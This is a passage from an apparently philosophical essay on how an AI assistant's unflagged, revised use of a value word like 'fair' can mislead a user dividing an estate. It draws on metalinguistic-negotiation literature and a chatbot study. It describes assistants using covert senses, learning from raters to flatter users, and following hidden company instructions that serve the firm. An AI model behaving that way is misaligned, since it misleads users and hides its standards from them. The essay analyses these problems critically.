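The result depends heavily on how confident she was that the assistant would use the ordinary sense. Suppose she had initially thought the two senses equally likely. The two situations would then have probabilities of 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, which add up to 0.55. Her new probability for F would be (0.15 + 0.40 × 0.30) ÷ 0.55 = 0.27 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.49, and she would think it about 0.73 likely that the assistant had used the revised sense.

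| | F: each gets what is due | B: greatest total benefit | Sense is revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| After an unflagged "fair" | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| After a marked "fair" | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| After an unflagged "fair", if she began with 0.50 for the revised sense | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

An unflagged "no" would mislead her just as badly in the other direction. Her belief in F would fall below 0.01, even though the assistant would have meant only that some other division does more good.

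The result does not depend much on treating F and B as independent. Suppose an equal division could give each child what is due only if it also produced the greatest total benefit. Learning B would then be some evidence for F. A marked answer would raise the probability of F from 0.30 to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.38, while an unflagged answer would raise it to about 0.92.

It depends more on how plausible she initially finds F. If she had given F a probability of only 0.05, an unflagged "fair" would have surprised her, and she would have thought it about 0.46 likely that the assistant meant something unusual by the word. Her belief in F would still have risen to about 0.57. People are therefore more likely to catch a change of sense when the ordinary reading sounds wrong to them than when they are asking because they don't know the answer.

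Her reasoning is sound. If 95 of every 100 assistants used "fair" in the ordinary sense, and her other estimates were accurate, F would be true in about 91 of every 100 cases in which she heard that answer. She goes wrong because this assistant is one of the other five, and she has no way of telling.

### False beliefs and changed usage

An unflagged use can have two different effects on a listener. One is a false belief about the world. The woman comes to think that an equal split gives her and her brother what each is due, but she still means the same thing by "fair". Her belief could turn out to be true, but she had reason to think it probably wasn't, and the assistant's answer gave her no evidence for it.

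The other effect is a silent change in how she uses the word afterwards. Suppose she had been certain that an equal split would not give her what she was due. When the assistant called the split fair, she might have trusted it and concluded that fairness must be about something else, such as what does the most good overall. A month later a cousin asks her how to divide his father's estate, and she tells him that the fair thing is whatever would do the most good, without asking who looked after his father. She has no false belief about what anyone is due, but she has stopped using "fair" to talk about it. The diner who had already tasted the chilli and lowered her threshold to suit the cook changed in the same way.

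Telling the woman what the assistant meant would correct the false belief, because her probability for F would drop back to 0.30. It would do much less to reverse the changed usage, because in that case she has already worked out roughly what the assistant meant and has no reason to return to her old standard.

It is harder to say how long such a change lasts. On Barker's account, someone who agrees that one chilli is tasty and that a second is tastier cannot then deny that the second is tasty, at least for the rest of the conversation. These commitments apply only to things of the same kind. In Barker's example, you can ask someone to give a tall glass to a short basketball player, although the player is far taller than the glass. Similarly, the woman might use the revised sense for wills and keep using the ordinary one for housework. Barker also accepts that standards can drift, so people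 are not bound today by what they said yesterday. His model therefore doesn't settle whether she would still use the revised sense when she spoke to her cousin a month later.

In *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, Ball (2018) draws the further conclusion from Lewis's theory that what people say depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. If so, the woman's later use of "fair" for total benefit might help determine what the assistant had said, though it would not change what she believed when she agreed to the split. This result would be uncomfortable, because her later compliance would count in favour of a reading she did not have in mind when she agreed.

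### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only two senses of "fair", although people also call a division fair because it meets needs or keeps a promise. It also assumes that the revised sense had occurred to the woman. If it had not, its starting probability would be zero and the answer would raise her belief in F to 1, so 0.91 is probably too low for many listeners.

It treats F as a claim that can be true or false, like a claim about how hot a chilli is, and not everyone would accept this. Barker suggests that norms could be part of the discourse, settled by people as they talk, but he says this will not help someone who believes norms exist independently of language. For such a person, F is a fact about the estate. If instead the family settles what each child is due by discussing it, the answer could mislead her about what they have settled or influence what they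 settle next.

The numbers also describe only what she believes. As Stevenson's account of emotive meaning would suggest, the word "fair" may make her feel better about the split without changing her view of what she is due. And because the numbers describe an ideal reasoner, experiments are needed to find out how far a chatbot's answers shift people's opinions.

Perhaps the most important omission from the calculation is the possibility that the assistant makes a mistake. Without it, if the woman later became certain that F was false, she would have to conclude that the assistant had been using the revised sense. But if an assistant using the ordinary sense wrongly says "fair" in a tenth of the cases where F is false, the two explanations have weights of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 for the revised sense and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for a mistake. She would then think it about 0.70 likely that the assistant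 had been wrong about the estate, and about 0.30 likely that it had used the revised sense.

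## Telling a revised use from a claim of fact

Suppose the assistant in the invented estate example says that an equal split is fair, and this time the woman objects: "No, it isn't. I looked after her for six years." They seem to disagree, but it is hard to tell what about. The assistant may have a fact wrong, perhaps thinking that her brother shared the caring. It may be using "fair" for whatever produces the greatest total benefit, while she uses it for a division that gives each child what is due. Or both may be talking about what is due, but differ over how much six years of caring entitles her to. She would have to answer each of these differently, and she can't tell from the word "fair" alone which one applies.

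### Negotiating without knowing it

If the assistant means total benefit, Plunkett and Sundell could call this exchange a metalinguistic negotiation even though neither party has noticed that the word is in dispute. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), they accept that many speakers would strongly resist the idea that they are debating language. The philosopher Herman Cappelen has cited this resistance as an objection to their analysis. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, they reply that speakers can care more about something else, as the radio caller did, and still be negotiating over a word. Speakers' protests are therefore weak evidence that the word is not in dispute.

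In *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) objects that the analysis implies that otherwise competent speakers are largely unaware of both what they are saying and what they are communicating. Its defenders must also explain how an apparently ordinary disagreement about chilli becomes a disagreement about a word. She argues that speakers who seem to contradict each other convey views about a word only when they know that they mean different things by it. If she is right, metalinguistic negotiations are much less common than Plunkett and Sundell suppose.

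On her view a covert use is not a negotiation, because the listener doesn't know that a proposal has been made. The woman can say "No, it isn't", but until she learns that the assistant means something else by "fair", the two of them are talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell could answer that people can disagree without ever having spoken, so a conflict over "fair" may exist whether or not she knows of it. That is true on their definition of disagreement, but the woman still cannot accept or reject a proposal she doesn't know about.

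Odrowąż-Sypniewska's condition may still be slightly too strong. The official who thinks only of the narrow definition of "torture" doesn't know that he and the well-read reporter differ, but she can still contest his use of the word. Only the listener's knowledge of the difference seems to matter.

Mankowitz (2021), in *How to have a metalinguistic dispute*, proposes that listeners reconstruct a speaker's view about a word through the kind of reasoning the philosopher Paul Grice described, by working out what a cooperative speaker must be trying to get across. The visitor at Barker's party can see how tall Feynman is, so he can infer that his host is telling him the local standard for "tall". Nothing prompts the woman to reason this way, because the assistant's answer already makes sense as a reply to her question.

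She might get a clue later. Chao, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and its Limits*, discusses a nineteenth-century trial over whether whale oil should be taxed as fish oil. The inspector and the oil merchant both knew that whales are air-breathing mammals, but the inspector applied "fish" to all sea creatures, while the merchant never applied it to mammals. Chao thinks that people in such disputes first assume they share a meaning, then discover from cues in the conversation that they don't. The merchant had reason to object as soon as the inspector called whale oil fish oil, even if he did not yet know what the inspector meant by "fish". If the assistant answered the woman's remark about the six years by asking how badly her brother needed the money, she too might begin to suspect that they were measuring different things.

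Another objection is based on charity, the principle that we should interpret people so that what they say and think is as reasonable as possible. Plunkett and Sundell's analysis allows both sides of the torture dispute to say something true, but it attributes several other mistakes to them. Both sides believe that they mean the same thing by "torture". If they don't, each has misunderstood the other, and each has been uncharitable by interpreting the other's claim as false when a true interpretation was available. A speaker who insists that she meant exactly what her opponent meant is also wrong about her own words.

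Rudolph's partial reply is that in some disputes one side says they are arguing about facts and the other says they are arguing about how to describe the facts. They can't both be right, so any analysis has to attribute a mistake to somebody. This doesn't help when both sides deny that they are arguing about a word, although Rudolph thinks the analysis may be defensible even then, since people are not always clear about what lies behind their disputes. The objection doesn't apply to the estate example, where what the assistant means is stipulated. A user of a real assistant isn't told what it means by "fair", and her most charitable first guess is that it uses the word as she does.

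### When people disagree about what kind of dispute they are having

Rudolph's main case is the argument over the 1619 Project, a 2019 collection of *New York Times Magazine* essays that placed slavery at the centre of American history. Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote in it that one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence was to protect slavery. Five historians wrote to the magazine to object that this was an error of fact rather than a matter of interpretation. They pointed out that many colonists had opposed slavery. The project's defenders knew this but still thought the claim was a legitimate reading of the evidence.

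If the two sides agreed about what the various colonists thought, they disagreed about how many colonists, and which ones, must have a motive before it counts as a motive of "the colonists". Rudolph therefore agrees with the defenders about the kind of dispute it was, but she doesn't infer that their interpretation was better. She also suggests that people who go on calling such a dispute factual may mean that it ought to be factual, because no acceptable use of the words would allow the other answer. A parent does something similar by saying "we don't jump on the bed" to a child who is jumping on it.

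Rudolph thinks that a speaker who avoids refutation by revising a word's meaning can still be criticised for the meaning he chose. In one of her examples, a speaker says that Sam isn't an eligible voter. When someone points out that Sam is an adult US citizen, he replies that he knows, but that he counts only landowners as eligible. Rudolph grants that the argument is now about words, but thinks he is on the wrong side of it. She gives four common grounds for criticising a choice of meaning: it departs wildly from prevalent usage, it hides or enables a moral harm, it ignores scientifically natural categories, or the speaker has adopted it in bad faith. Good reasons can outweigh any of these. For example, activists were right to describe forced sex within marriage as "rape", even though this went against both the law and the usage of their time.

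By these standards the assistant's "fair" does better than the landowner's "eligible", since people do sometimes defend a division by saying that it does the most good. But it makes it harder for the woman to describe one possible wrong, that nobody has taken her work into account. Scientific categories matter little here. Bad faith would be hard to detect in one conversation, but it might show if the assistant told her brother in another that years of caring do entitle a person to more. Rudolph mentions a similar complaint about one of the historians, who had raised no objection when reviewing a book that made much the same claim about the Revolution.

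### What counts as a revised sense

Whether a sense is revised depends on the listener, because different listeners reasonably assume different senses. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. An astronomer who told a colleague soon afterwards that Pluto was not a planet was using the word as the colleague would expect. If he had said it to someone who had learnt the nine planets at school and missed the news, he would have been using a revised sense. For a listener who knew that both senses were in use, neither would have been revised, but she could reasonably have asked which one he meant.

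"Fair" is similarly unsettled. People call a division fair because the shares are equal, because it meets needs, or because it rewards work. The woman's six years of caring narrow down which sense to expect. If a stranger asked the same question without mentioning any caring, the expected sense would be much less clear, and it would be harder to tell whether the assistant had revised it.

A speaker can also end up with an unexpected sense by mistake. Rudolph imagines someone who says that Buffalo is in the Midwest because he thinks the official census region includes western New York. He withdraws the claim when he learns that it doesn't, because he always meant to follow the official definition. Rudolph thinks that whether to call this a factual dispute is itself a matter of interpretation. Similarly, the assistant might aim to use "fair" as most people do and be wrong about how they use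 it. Its sense of the word would still be revised, because the woman would have expected a different one.

### A speaker who claims to state the real meaning

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside speakers' heads. In the standard argument for it, from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not H2O. Most people judge that this liquid is not water, and that it was not water even in 1750, when nobody could have told the difference. If they are right, "water" meant H2O before anyone knew any chemistry, and the chemists who announced that water is H2O were reporting a discovery rather than proposing a new usage.

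Someone could defend the assistant by arguing that fairness may really be whatever produces the greatest total benefit, just as water is H2O. The woman would then have been wrong about fairness all her life, and the assistant would have used "fair" in its real meaning.

Rudolph notes that externalism is true of a word to the extent that people use it that way. They use "water" as if it named something with a hidden nature for chemists to discover. People may treat "fair" similarly, since they often think an argument could show their idea of fairness to be mistaken. But showing that they have been talking about total benefit all along would take a good deal of argument, and the assistant has offered none. Even if the claim were true, the woman would be misled. On hearing that an equal split is fair, she would conclude that someone had weighed her six years against her brother's claim, which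 nobody has done. So the assistant should still tell her what it means by "fair", just as a chemist should say "H2O" to a listener who has never heard of it if the answer depends on the chemistry.

Speakers can also disagree about what settles a word's meaning without realizing it. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, classify disputes of this kind. In an invented example, a teacher leaves the meaning of "planet" to astronomers, while a parent thinks everyday usage decides it. They could argue about Pluto for some time before either noticed this difference.

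Cappelen also objects that Plunkett and Sundell assume speakers have a control over meaning that they lack if externalism is true. Chao answers that a metalinguistic negotiation acts directly only on what people believe and presuppose about a word. It can affect the word's meaning only indirectly, if enough people change how they use it. This account covers the estate example, where the assistant's answer can change what the woman takes "fair" to mean without changing the word's meaning in English.

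### Value disputes that are not about words

Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that two people who agree on all the facts can disagree about value without negotiating over a word. She argues against Sundell's proposal that disputes about taste and beauty are metalinguistic. In her view, a negotiation about "beautiful" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about beauty.

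To show that it is not enough, she imagines a superficial and sexist critic who refuses to praise an exceptional painter. The painter seduces him, and he then writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word suit his interests but have nothing to do with the painting. If the only question were how best to use "beautiful" given the speakers' goals, infatuation could be a good reason. In the estate example, the brother might want people to call an equal split fair because he needs the money, but his need is no reason to think the split is fair.

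Marques cites experimental work by Liao, McNally and Meskin (2016) to show that a dispute about beauty doesn't require a negotiation. Their results suggest that aesthetic adjectives, unlike "tall", rely on fairly stable standards that don't have to come from the immediate conversation. Two people who have never met could therefore disagree about whether a painting is beautiful without trying to coordinate on a use of the word. Marques conjectures that the same holds for other value terms.

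The conjecture is plausible for "fair". The woman and her brother could both agree that a fair division gives each child what is due, and that she did all the caring, but still disagree about what the caring entitles her to. A defender of the metalinguistic analysis could say that they attach different standards to "due", but that would turn almost any disagreement about value into a disagreement about a word. The woman then could not say that her brother understands her perfectly well and is wrong.

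### Three tests and where they fail

**Does the dispute continue once both sides agree on the facts?** Suppose the woman and the assistant agree on who did the caring, how much money there is, how well off each child is and which division would do the most good. If she still says that an equal split is unfair and the assistant still says that it is fair, their disagreement was not just about the facts. But it might be about value, as Marques argues, so this test cannot show that they mean different things by "fair". The test can also miss a dispute that is partly about meaning. The speaker who was wrong about the census region dropped his claim when he learnt the facts, although the argument was partly about what to call "the Midwest". And if the woman accepts the assistant's answer, there is no dispute to test.

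She can avoid this last problem by changing the facts instead. She could ask whether an equal split would still be fair if she had looked after her mother for twenty years, and then whether it would be fair if her brother were very poor. If the assistant uses "fair" to mean total benefit, the extra years should not change its answer, provided they make no difference to what she or her brother needs now, but her brother's poverty should. If it means what is due, it should at least take the extra years into account. This reveals what the answer depends on, but not necessarily what the assistant means by "fair", because a speaker who means exactly what she does would also ignore the extra years if they thought that caring for a parent earns nothing.

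Chao suggests a related check, asking what a speaker's belief rests on. A student who tells a flat-Earther that the Earth isn't flat learnt this from a parent or a textbook, and it would be silly to say the two are negotiating over the word "Earth". The merchant's belief that no fish is a mammal rests on what he takes "fish" to refer to. The check gives no clear result for the assistant's verdict, which rests on both a fact about benefit and a definition that makes benefit count as fairness.

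Soria-Ruiz (2021) looks for signs of a metalinguistic negotiation in the speakers' wording. One speaker can put the opening claim after "consider", as in "I consider Secretariat an athlete", and the other can reply by comparing labels, as in "he's more a machine than an athlete". According to Soria-Ruiz, some purely evaluative disputes lack features like these. These signs don't help the woman much, because "I consider an equal split fair" sounds natural whichever sense of "fair" the assistant is using.

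**Can the speakers restate the dispute without the word?** In the whale case, the inspector could say that whales live in the sea, and the merchant could say that they are mammals. Both statements are true, so the two would only have to settle which animals the tax should cover. Without the word "fair", the assistant would have to talk about total benefit, and the woman would know that it had not answered her question. This is probably the most useful test for her, because she can apply it with a single request and doesn't have to disagree with the answer first.

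Asking the assistant to restate its claim without the disputed word works less well when the replacement is another value term. The assistant might say that an equal split gives each child what is due, and again mean total benefit by "due". The user would then have to ask about "due", and perhaps about "deserve" after that. A restatement in plain descriptive terms avoids this, but if she and the assistant both use the disputed word to mean what is due, the restatement may leave out what they disagree about. She also needs a reason to ask for a restatement, and a covert use doesn't give her one.

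**Would the definition surprise the listener?** If the assistant told the woman that by "fair" it meant whatever produces the greatest total benefit, she would very likely be surprised. This test comes closest to the definition of a revised sense, which depends on what she would assume. But people are often surprised by accurate accounts of words they use well. Someone in 1750 would have been surprised to hear that water is H2O, even though, if externalism is right, that account doesn't revise the meaning of "water". The test can also miss a revised sense if it comes too late, because the woman may have already adjusted her use of "fair" to fit the assistant's answer. It would be better to put the definition to someone who had heard only her question.

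### What language models can detect

A system that could recognise disputes about meaning might spare the woman some of this work. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) survey research on how language models handle language about language, drawing mainly on the work of their own two groups. One question they list is how well models can tell whether someone is using a word or mentioning it. They point to a 2024 dissertation by Michael Kranzlein, who trained a system to label definitions, and terms whose meaning is under discussion, in three decades of US Supreme Court opinions. They also cite a 2024 paper by Gligorić and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that systems unable to tell use from mention "censor counterspeech", and that teaching them the distinction helps. A system that misses the distinction could, for example, wrongly remove a post that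 quotes a slur to condemn it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos list separately the question of whether the distinction can be traced to a model's internal representations.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the problem in the estate example. The assistant uses "fair" rather than mentioning it, so the detector would correctly label the word as used. To catch the revised sense, a system would have to compare it with the sense the woman would expect.

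Research on legal interpretation comes closer to this. In one prompt, a contractor insured for "landscaping" work installs an in-ground trampoline, a child is injured on it, and the model must decide whether ordinary English speakers would count the job as landscaping. According to Schneider and Anastasopoulos, state-of-the-art models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how the question is framed, and their answers correlate to some extent with people's judgments, but they sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no. The results suggest that a model can identify to some extent what people ordinarily mean by a word, but don't show that it would detect when its own use, or that of one speaker in a two-person conversation, had departed from that meaning.

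The woman could also ask the assistant what it meant by "fair". But Schneider and Anastasopoulos treat it as an open question how well a model's explicit statements about language match how it uses language, and they cite a paper by Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) titled *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language*. If the assistant gave her a definition, she would have reason to check it by changing the number of years or her brother's income and seeing whether the answers fitted the definition. She should word each question in more than one way, because a model that is sensitive to framing may change its answer for reasons unrelated to fairness.

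## What changes when one of the speakers is an AI system

When people argue about what a word means, their relationship affects how far each can press their own definition. An employee can rarely overrule a manager's definition, while two friends can argue freely. The woman in the invented estate example and her assistant are neither colleagues nor friends, and it isn't obvious which of them has more power. Podosky, in *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement*, offers a way to compare them.

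### The head chef and the sous-chef

Fig, the head chef of a restaurant, and Fil, her sous-chef, are deciding what to put on the menu. Fil says that cows aren't food, because they are persons. Fig answers that of course cows are food, since they are on menus everywhere. So far, they could be two friends arguing. Then Fig loses patience with Fil's animal advocacy and announces that in this restaurant cows are food, and Fil replies, "Yes, chef."

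Podosky calls any contribution to a dispute about a word a metalinguistic move. A move has a type, which is the kind of speech act it is, and an impression, which is how much it affects the dispute. Fil was making a proposal. Fig's last remark was a requirement, which is a kind of directive, as are prohibitions and permissions. Perhaps Fil could have issued a directive too, but it would have achieved nothing, whereas Fig's ended the argument because Fil could lose his job.

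A speaker's metalinguistic agency consists of the moves she can make and the impression they leave. It can be local (relative to one other speaker) or global (across many conversations). Fil has little local agency with Fig, though he might have plenty with his vegan friends. Two speakers are metalinguistic peers if they can make roughly the same moves and leave roughly the same impression. Peers might both have very little agency, for example if they are strangers too polite to contradict each other.

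Podosky complains that philosophers mostly discuss disputes between peers who both have a lot of agency, although such disputes are probably in the minority. He doesn't think inequality is always unfair. For example, a medical intern should normally accept an attending doctor's use of a medical term. But in another example, a woman tells a man at work that he sexually harassed her by brushing against her, and he replies that she is too sensitive and that the contact was too trivial to count. If their colleagues regard men as the more reasonable sex, the man's use of "sexual harassment" may prevail for that reason alone, and the woman may begin to doubt her understanding of the term.

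### What the user and the assistant can each do

The user of a chatbot seems at first to have the head chef's authority over how words are used. The woman can tell the assistant that in this conversation "fair" has to take account of who did the caring, and it will normally comply. She can object as often as she likes without risk, and she can leave. The assistant can't require her to use a word in a particular way or punish her for refusing.

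The assistant's advantage is the impression its moves leave. It writes fluently and can supply a reason or an example for almost any usage. It will not inherit any of the money, so it appears neutral, and she has less reason to be suspicious of its choice of words than of her brother's. She has also come to it for advice, which suggests that she is already prepared to defer. Experiments are needed to establish how far chatbots actually persuade people. Podosky leaves open how to measure the agency of someone who can make fewer moves but whose moves leave a stronger impression, which is roughly the assistant's position.

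The answer probably depends on whether she knows that the word is in dispute. If she does, she has at least as much control as the assistant, because she can impose her own definition or ignore the one it offers. If she doesn't, she could still do either but has no reason to. Fil lost his argument, but he knew what it was about and could take it up again after work. The woman may divide the estate by the assistant's standard without knowing that it has replaced her own.

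If she asked what an "executor" was, the assistant would very likely know better than she did, and she should accept its usage, much as the intern accepts the doctor's. It has no similar expertise in what "fair" should mean between a brother and sister. It may have more philosophical arguments than she does, but that is a reason for her to hear them, and she heard none. In earlier work on gaslighting, Podosky held that people are entitled to have their own understanding of a shared word considered when a conversation settles what it will express. The assistant did not consider hers. Even so, this is not what he calls metalinguistic injustice, which requires control that comes from prejudice against a social group. He leaves open whether such cases involve other wrongs.

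### Speakers who do not care which sense is better

Fig and Fil both seem to believe what they say about food. *Conceptual Domination* (Shields, 2021) argues that philosophers assume such sincerity too readily. They make what Shields calls the Inquiry Assumption, that people who argue for a way of using a word are trying to find the correct or best one.

The main counterexample is the narrow definition of "torture" in an August 2002 memorandum by Jay Bybee, then an assistant attorney general. The legal scholar David Luban later told Congress that the Justice Department's interrogation memoranda read as if they had been worked backwards from the conclusion that waterboarding was permissible. Bybee's memorandum did not cite *United States v. Lee*, in which a court upheld the convictions of law enforcement officials who had waterboarded prisoners to extract confessions. Luban said any lawyer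 could find the case in seconds by searching for "water torture".

If Luban is right, the people who wrote the memorandum had no interest in which definition was best. Shields calls what they did conceptual domination, which means exploiting institutions to spread and enforce a view of a concept because the view serves interests that are irrelevant to inquiry or interfere with it. The content of the view doesn't affect whether this is domination. A lobbyist who drafts a law treating spending money as a form of speech because it would profit his clients is engaged in domination, but a scholar who sincerely reaches the same view is not.

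Shields accuses Plunkett and Sundell of treating the two sides of their torture dispute as inquirers. Plunkett and Sundell reply that they never assumed either side was acting in good faith or trying to find the best definition, and that such cases are important instances of metalinguistic negotiation. They are right about their own theory, which allows speakers any motive. But the distinction between inquirers and dominators is useful to anyone who has to respond to them, because a good argument might change an inquirer's mind but not a dominator's.

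It is usually hard to tell from one conversation which kind of speaker someone is. Shields recommends looking at how a person behaves over time and across occasions, especially after someone points out that they have used their position to settle a question about a word. Even then, people may disagree. Shields counts Fig as a dominator, while Podosky allows that her greater control might be fair.

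An assistant has no clients or career to protect, so any interest of this kind more likely belongs to the company behind it. Suppose a company's assistant calls personal data "private" as long as no human being reads it, and the company chose this sense because it sells advertising based on the data. If it did so to get the public to accept that sense, this would be close to conceptual domination. It would not be if the company's engineers honestly thought this the best sense of "private", or had never thought about the word, although users would receive exactly the same answers. Inviting users to comment would not settle whether this was domination, because the company could ignore them, like the manager Shields describes who holds regular meetings to listen to employees' ideas and then takes none of them into account.

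### Where an assistant's sense of a word comes from

A company can also give its assistant an unexpected sense of a word without meaning to. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. The model learns how the writers used words, including uses that are common only in certain kinds of text. In some economics textbooks, the standard for judging a division is the total benefit it produces. If the woman's question resembled an exercise in one of them, perhaps because she had listed all the sums involved, the assistant might use "fair" in the textbook's sense.

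Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, and they may write guidelines about what counts as a fair or harmful answer. A guideline has to be precise enough for different people to apply it the same way, so it may define a word more narrowly than ordinary speakers do. Suppose a developer defines "harm" as physical injury or financial loss to decide which requests the assistant should refuse. If the assistant also used that definition in its other answers, it might tell a father that moving house would not harm his children, when he was worried that they would be lonely.

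Part of this training often relies on raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters picked. If raters tend to like reassuring answers, the assistant may learn to call a division fair whenever the user seems to hope it is. It would then have no consistent standard of fairness. This could be harder to correct than a bad guideline, because there would be no definition to find and rewrite.

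The last possibility is a deliberate instruction. Companies that build products on a model commonly give it written instructions that users don't see. A firm that administers estates could tell its assistant to call equal splits fair, because equal splits are the quickest for the firm to process. In this case the firm has decided how the assistant will use the word and has a reason not to tell the woman.

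She can't tell from "Yes, it is fair" which of these explanations is correct. The difference matters mainly to whoever has to correct the assistant or take responsibility for what it told her.

### The same concept in English and Japanese

A comparison of two languages provides some evidence that developers' later choices affect how an assistant applies an ordinary concept. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots whether people in short stories knew how to do something. English and Japanese speakers had already given very different answers about these stories. In one, a person who has never skied learns about it from textbooks and videos. In another, a person becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without training. Most Japanese speakers said that the first person knew how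 to ski and that the second did not know how to sing well, while most English speakers said the opposite. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the two languages express different concepts, and that each group is right in its own language.

Between June and September 2024, the researchers gave the stories to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini in both languages. Each chatbot translated the stories, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. They asked each chatbot for a yes-or-no answer in five separate chats, and asked five more times if the answers varied. The table shows the share of people who attributed the know-how, and the number of each chatbot's answers in which it did so.

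| | Skier, English | Skier, Japanese | Singer, English | Singer, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Copilot agreed with the majority of speakers in each language, while ChatGPT and Claude gave the same answer in both. In both languages, Gemini's answers about the singer were the opposite of what people said. The pattern was slightly less clear in parallel stories about swimming and cycling. Copilot, for instance, said in Japanese that the swimmer lacked the know-how, although it had attributed it to the skier.

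Copilot and ChatGPT-4o were both built on GPT-4o, so Mizumoto and colleagues put the questions to that model directly. Its answers matched neither chatbot's. The researchers think the two companies probably trained their products according to different policies, though they admit that the differences may be unintended effects of training for other purposes. Hidden instructions or Copilot's "Stricter" setting, which the researchers had selected, could also explain the differences. In English, GPT-4o attributed the know-how in only about a quarter of its answers about the singer, compared with 79% of people, so the researchers are generous in describing its answers to that case as mostly in line with those of ordinary speakers.

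An English speaker who asked ChatGPT about the singer would have got an answer that most English speakers reject, with no indication that the chatbot was applying an unusual standard. Making every chatbot give the same answer in both languages would not have helped, since any single answer would conflict with what most speakers of one of the languages would say.

The chatbots also showed no settled standard when challenged. When the researchers told a chatbot that it had answered the same question differently in another chat, none consistently stood by its answer, and ChatGPT and Claude did not even correct themselves in a consistent direction. Copilot conceded that its English and Japanese answers contradicted each other, although each agreed with most speakers of that language. Only Gemini sometimes defended giving different answers in the two languages, though not very coherently.

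The study covers only one concept, knowing how to ski, which is not a value term. It includes two languages and only a few trials for each chatbot, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. The results make it plausible that two assistants built on one model could differ over what "fair" means, but they don't show how often current assistants do.

### Whether an assistant can propose a usage

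Podosky reports that the philosopher Nat Hansen defines a metalinguistic proposal as a speech act in which the speaker intends the audience to gain a reason to use an expression in a certain way. If a chatbot has no intentions, it can't make a proposal in this sense, however it uses the word "fair".

Sometimes a person can supply the missing intention. The estate firm that wrote the hidden instruction intended its customers to hear equal splits described as fair, and the assistant could be delivering the firm's message. But nobody supplies that intention if the assistant's sense of "fair" came from a pattern in the training data that nobody selected, or from raters who preferred reassuring answers but had no intention about how the word would be used.

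A more basic doubt is whether a chatbot's words mean anything at all. One reason to think they do is that people can use words meaningfully without knowing much about them. *Linguistic imposters* (Kazankov and Yi, 2024) gives the example of "oolong". Most English speakers have never heard the word or aren't sure how to use it, but when they say it, it plausibly still means semi-oxidised tea, because they defer to experts on tea. A chatbot's words might similarly take their meanings from the people whose writing it learnt from.

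But someone who defers to an expert is willing to be corrected, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can be willing to do anything. Mizumoto and colleagues note that, for many philosophers, meaning something by a word takes more than a disposition to use it in a certain way, because speakers can judge their own dispositions to be wrong and try to change them. The chatbots in their study changed their answers when challenged, but too erratically to suggest that they had recognised a mistake about the word. The researchers leave open whether such systems have concepts at all.

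If a chatbot's words do take their meanings from the wider community, a real assistant that called an equal split fair because it maximised total benefit would be claiming that the split was fair in the ordinary sense, not a revised one. Its reason wouldn't show this, and the claim might be wrong. The invented example rules this out by stipulating that the assistant uses "fair" in a revised sense, but the woman would be misled in either case.

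The effect of using a word in a certain way does not depend on anyone's intention. A misprint that swapped two definitions in a dictionary could change how its readers used both words, although nobody had proposed the change. The "impression" of a move, in Podosky's term, is also an effect, so an assistant's use of a word could have one even if it was not strictly a proposal. It therefore seems best to call a use a proposal only when a person has chosen it, and to call other cases unflagged uses. Whether a use without any intention behind it can be manipulative is a separate question.

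### Hijacked words and unwitting misuse

People also spread new senses of words without intending to. Anderson's *Linguistic Hijacking* (2020) discusses cases in which dominant groups misuse a word that marginalised groups rely on to describe their oppression, and so spread ignorance about it. The speakers need not have any political motive. The main example is calling affirmative action "racist". Anderson holds that racism necessarily involves systemic oppression, and accepts that people who reject this theory will disagree about which uses are hijackings.

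According to Anderson, hijacking works by changing whom people defer to. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a man named Eric says that affirmative action is racist against white people. At university he studies critical race theory, comes to defer to his professors about what "racist" means, and decides that he was wrong. If he had been disposed to defer only to people who call any differential treatment by race "racism", he would have meant differential treatment by the word, and his original sentence would have been true but not about racism.

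Anderson represents a community as a network in which an arrow runs from each person to every other, weighted by the probability that the first would defer to the second if they discussed a given word. What someone means by the word depends on how the people she defers to use it. Some speakers, called "deference magnets", attract deference because they seem especially competent. Anderson follows the philosopher Tyler Burge in taking competence to consist of abilities such as drawing distinctions, making meanings more precise and offering counterexamples, in ways that other competent speakers find persuasive. Chatbots do all of these things on request, so an assistant could become a deference magnet without any social position.

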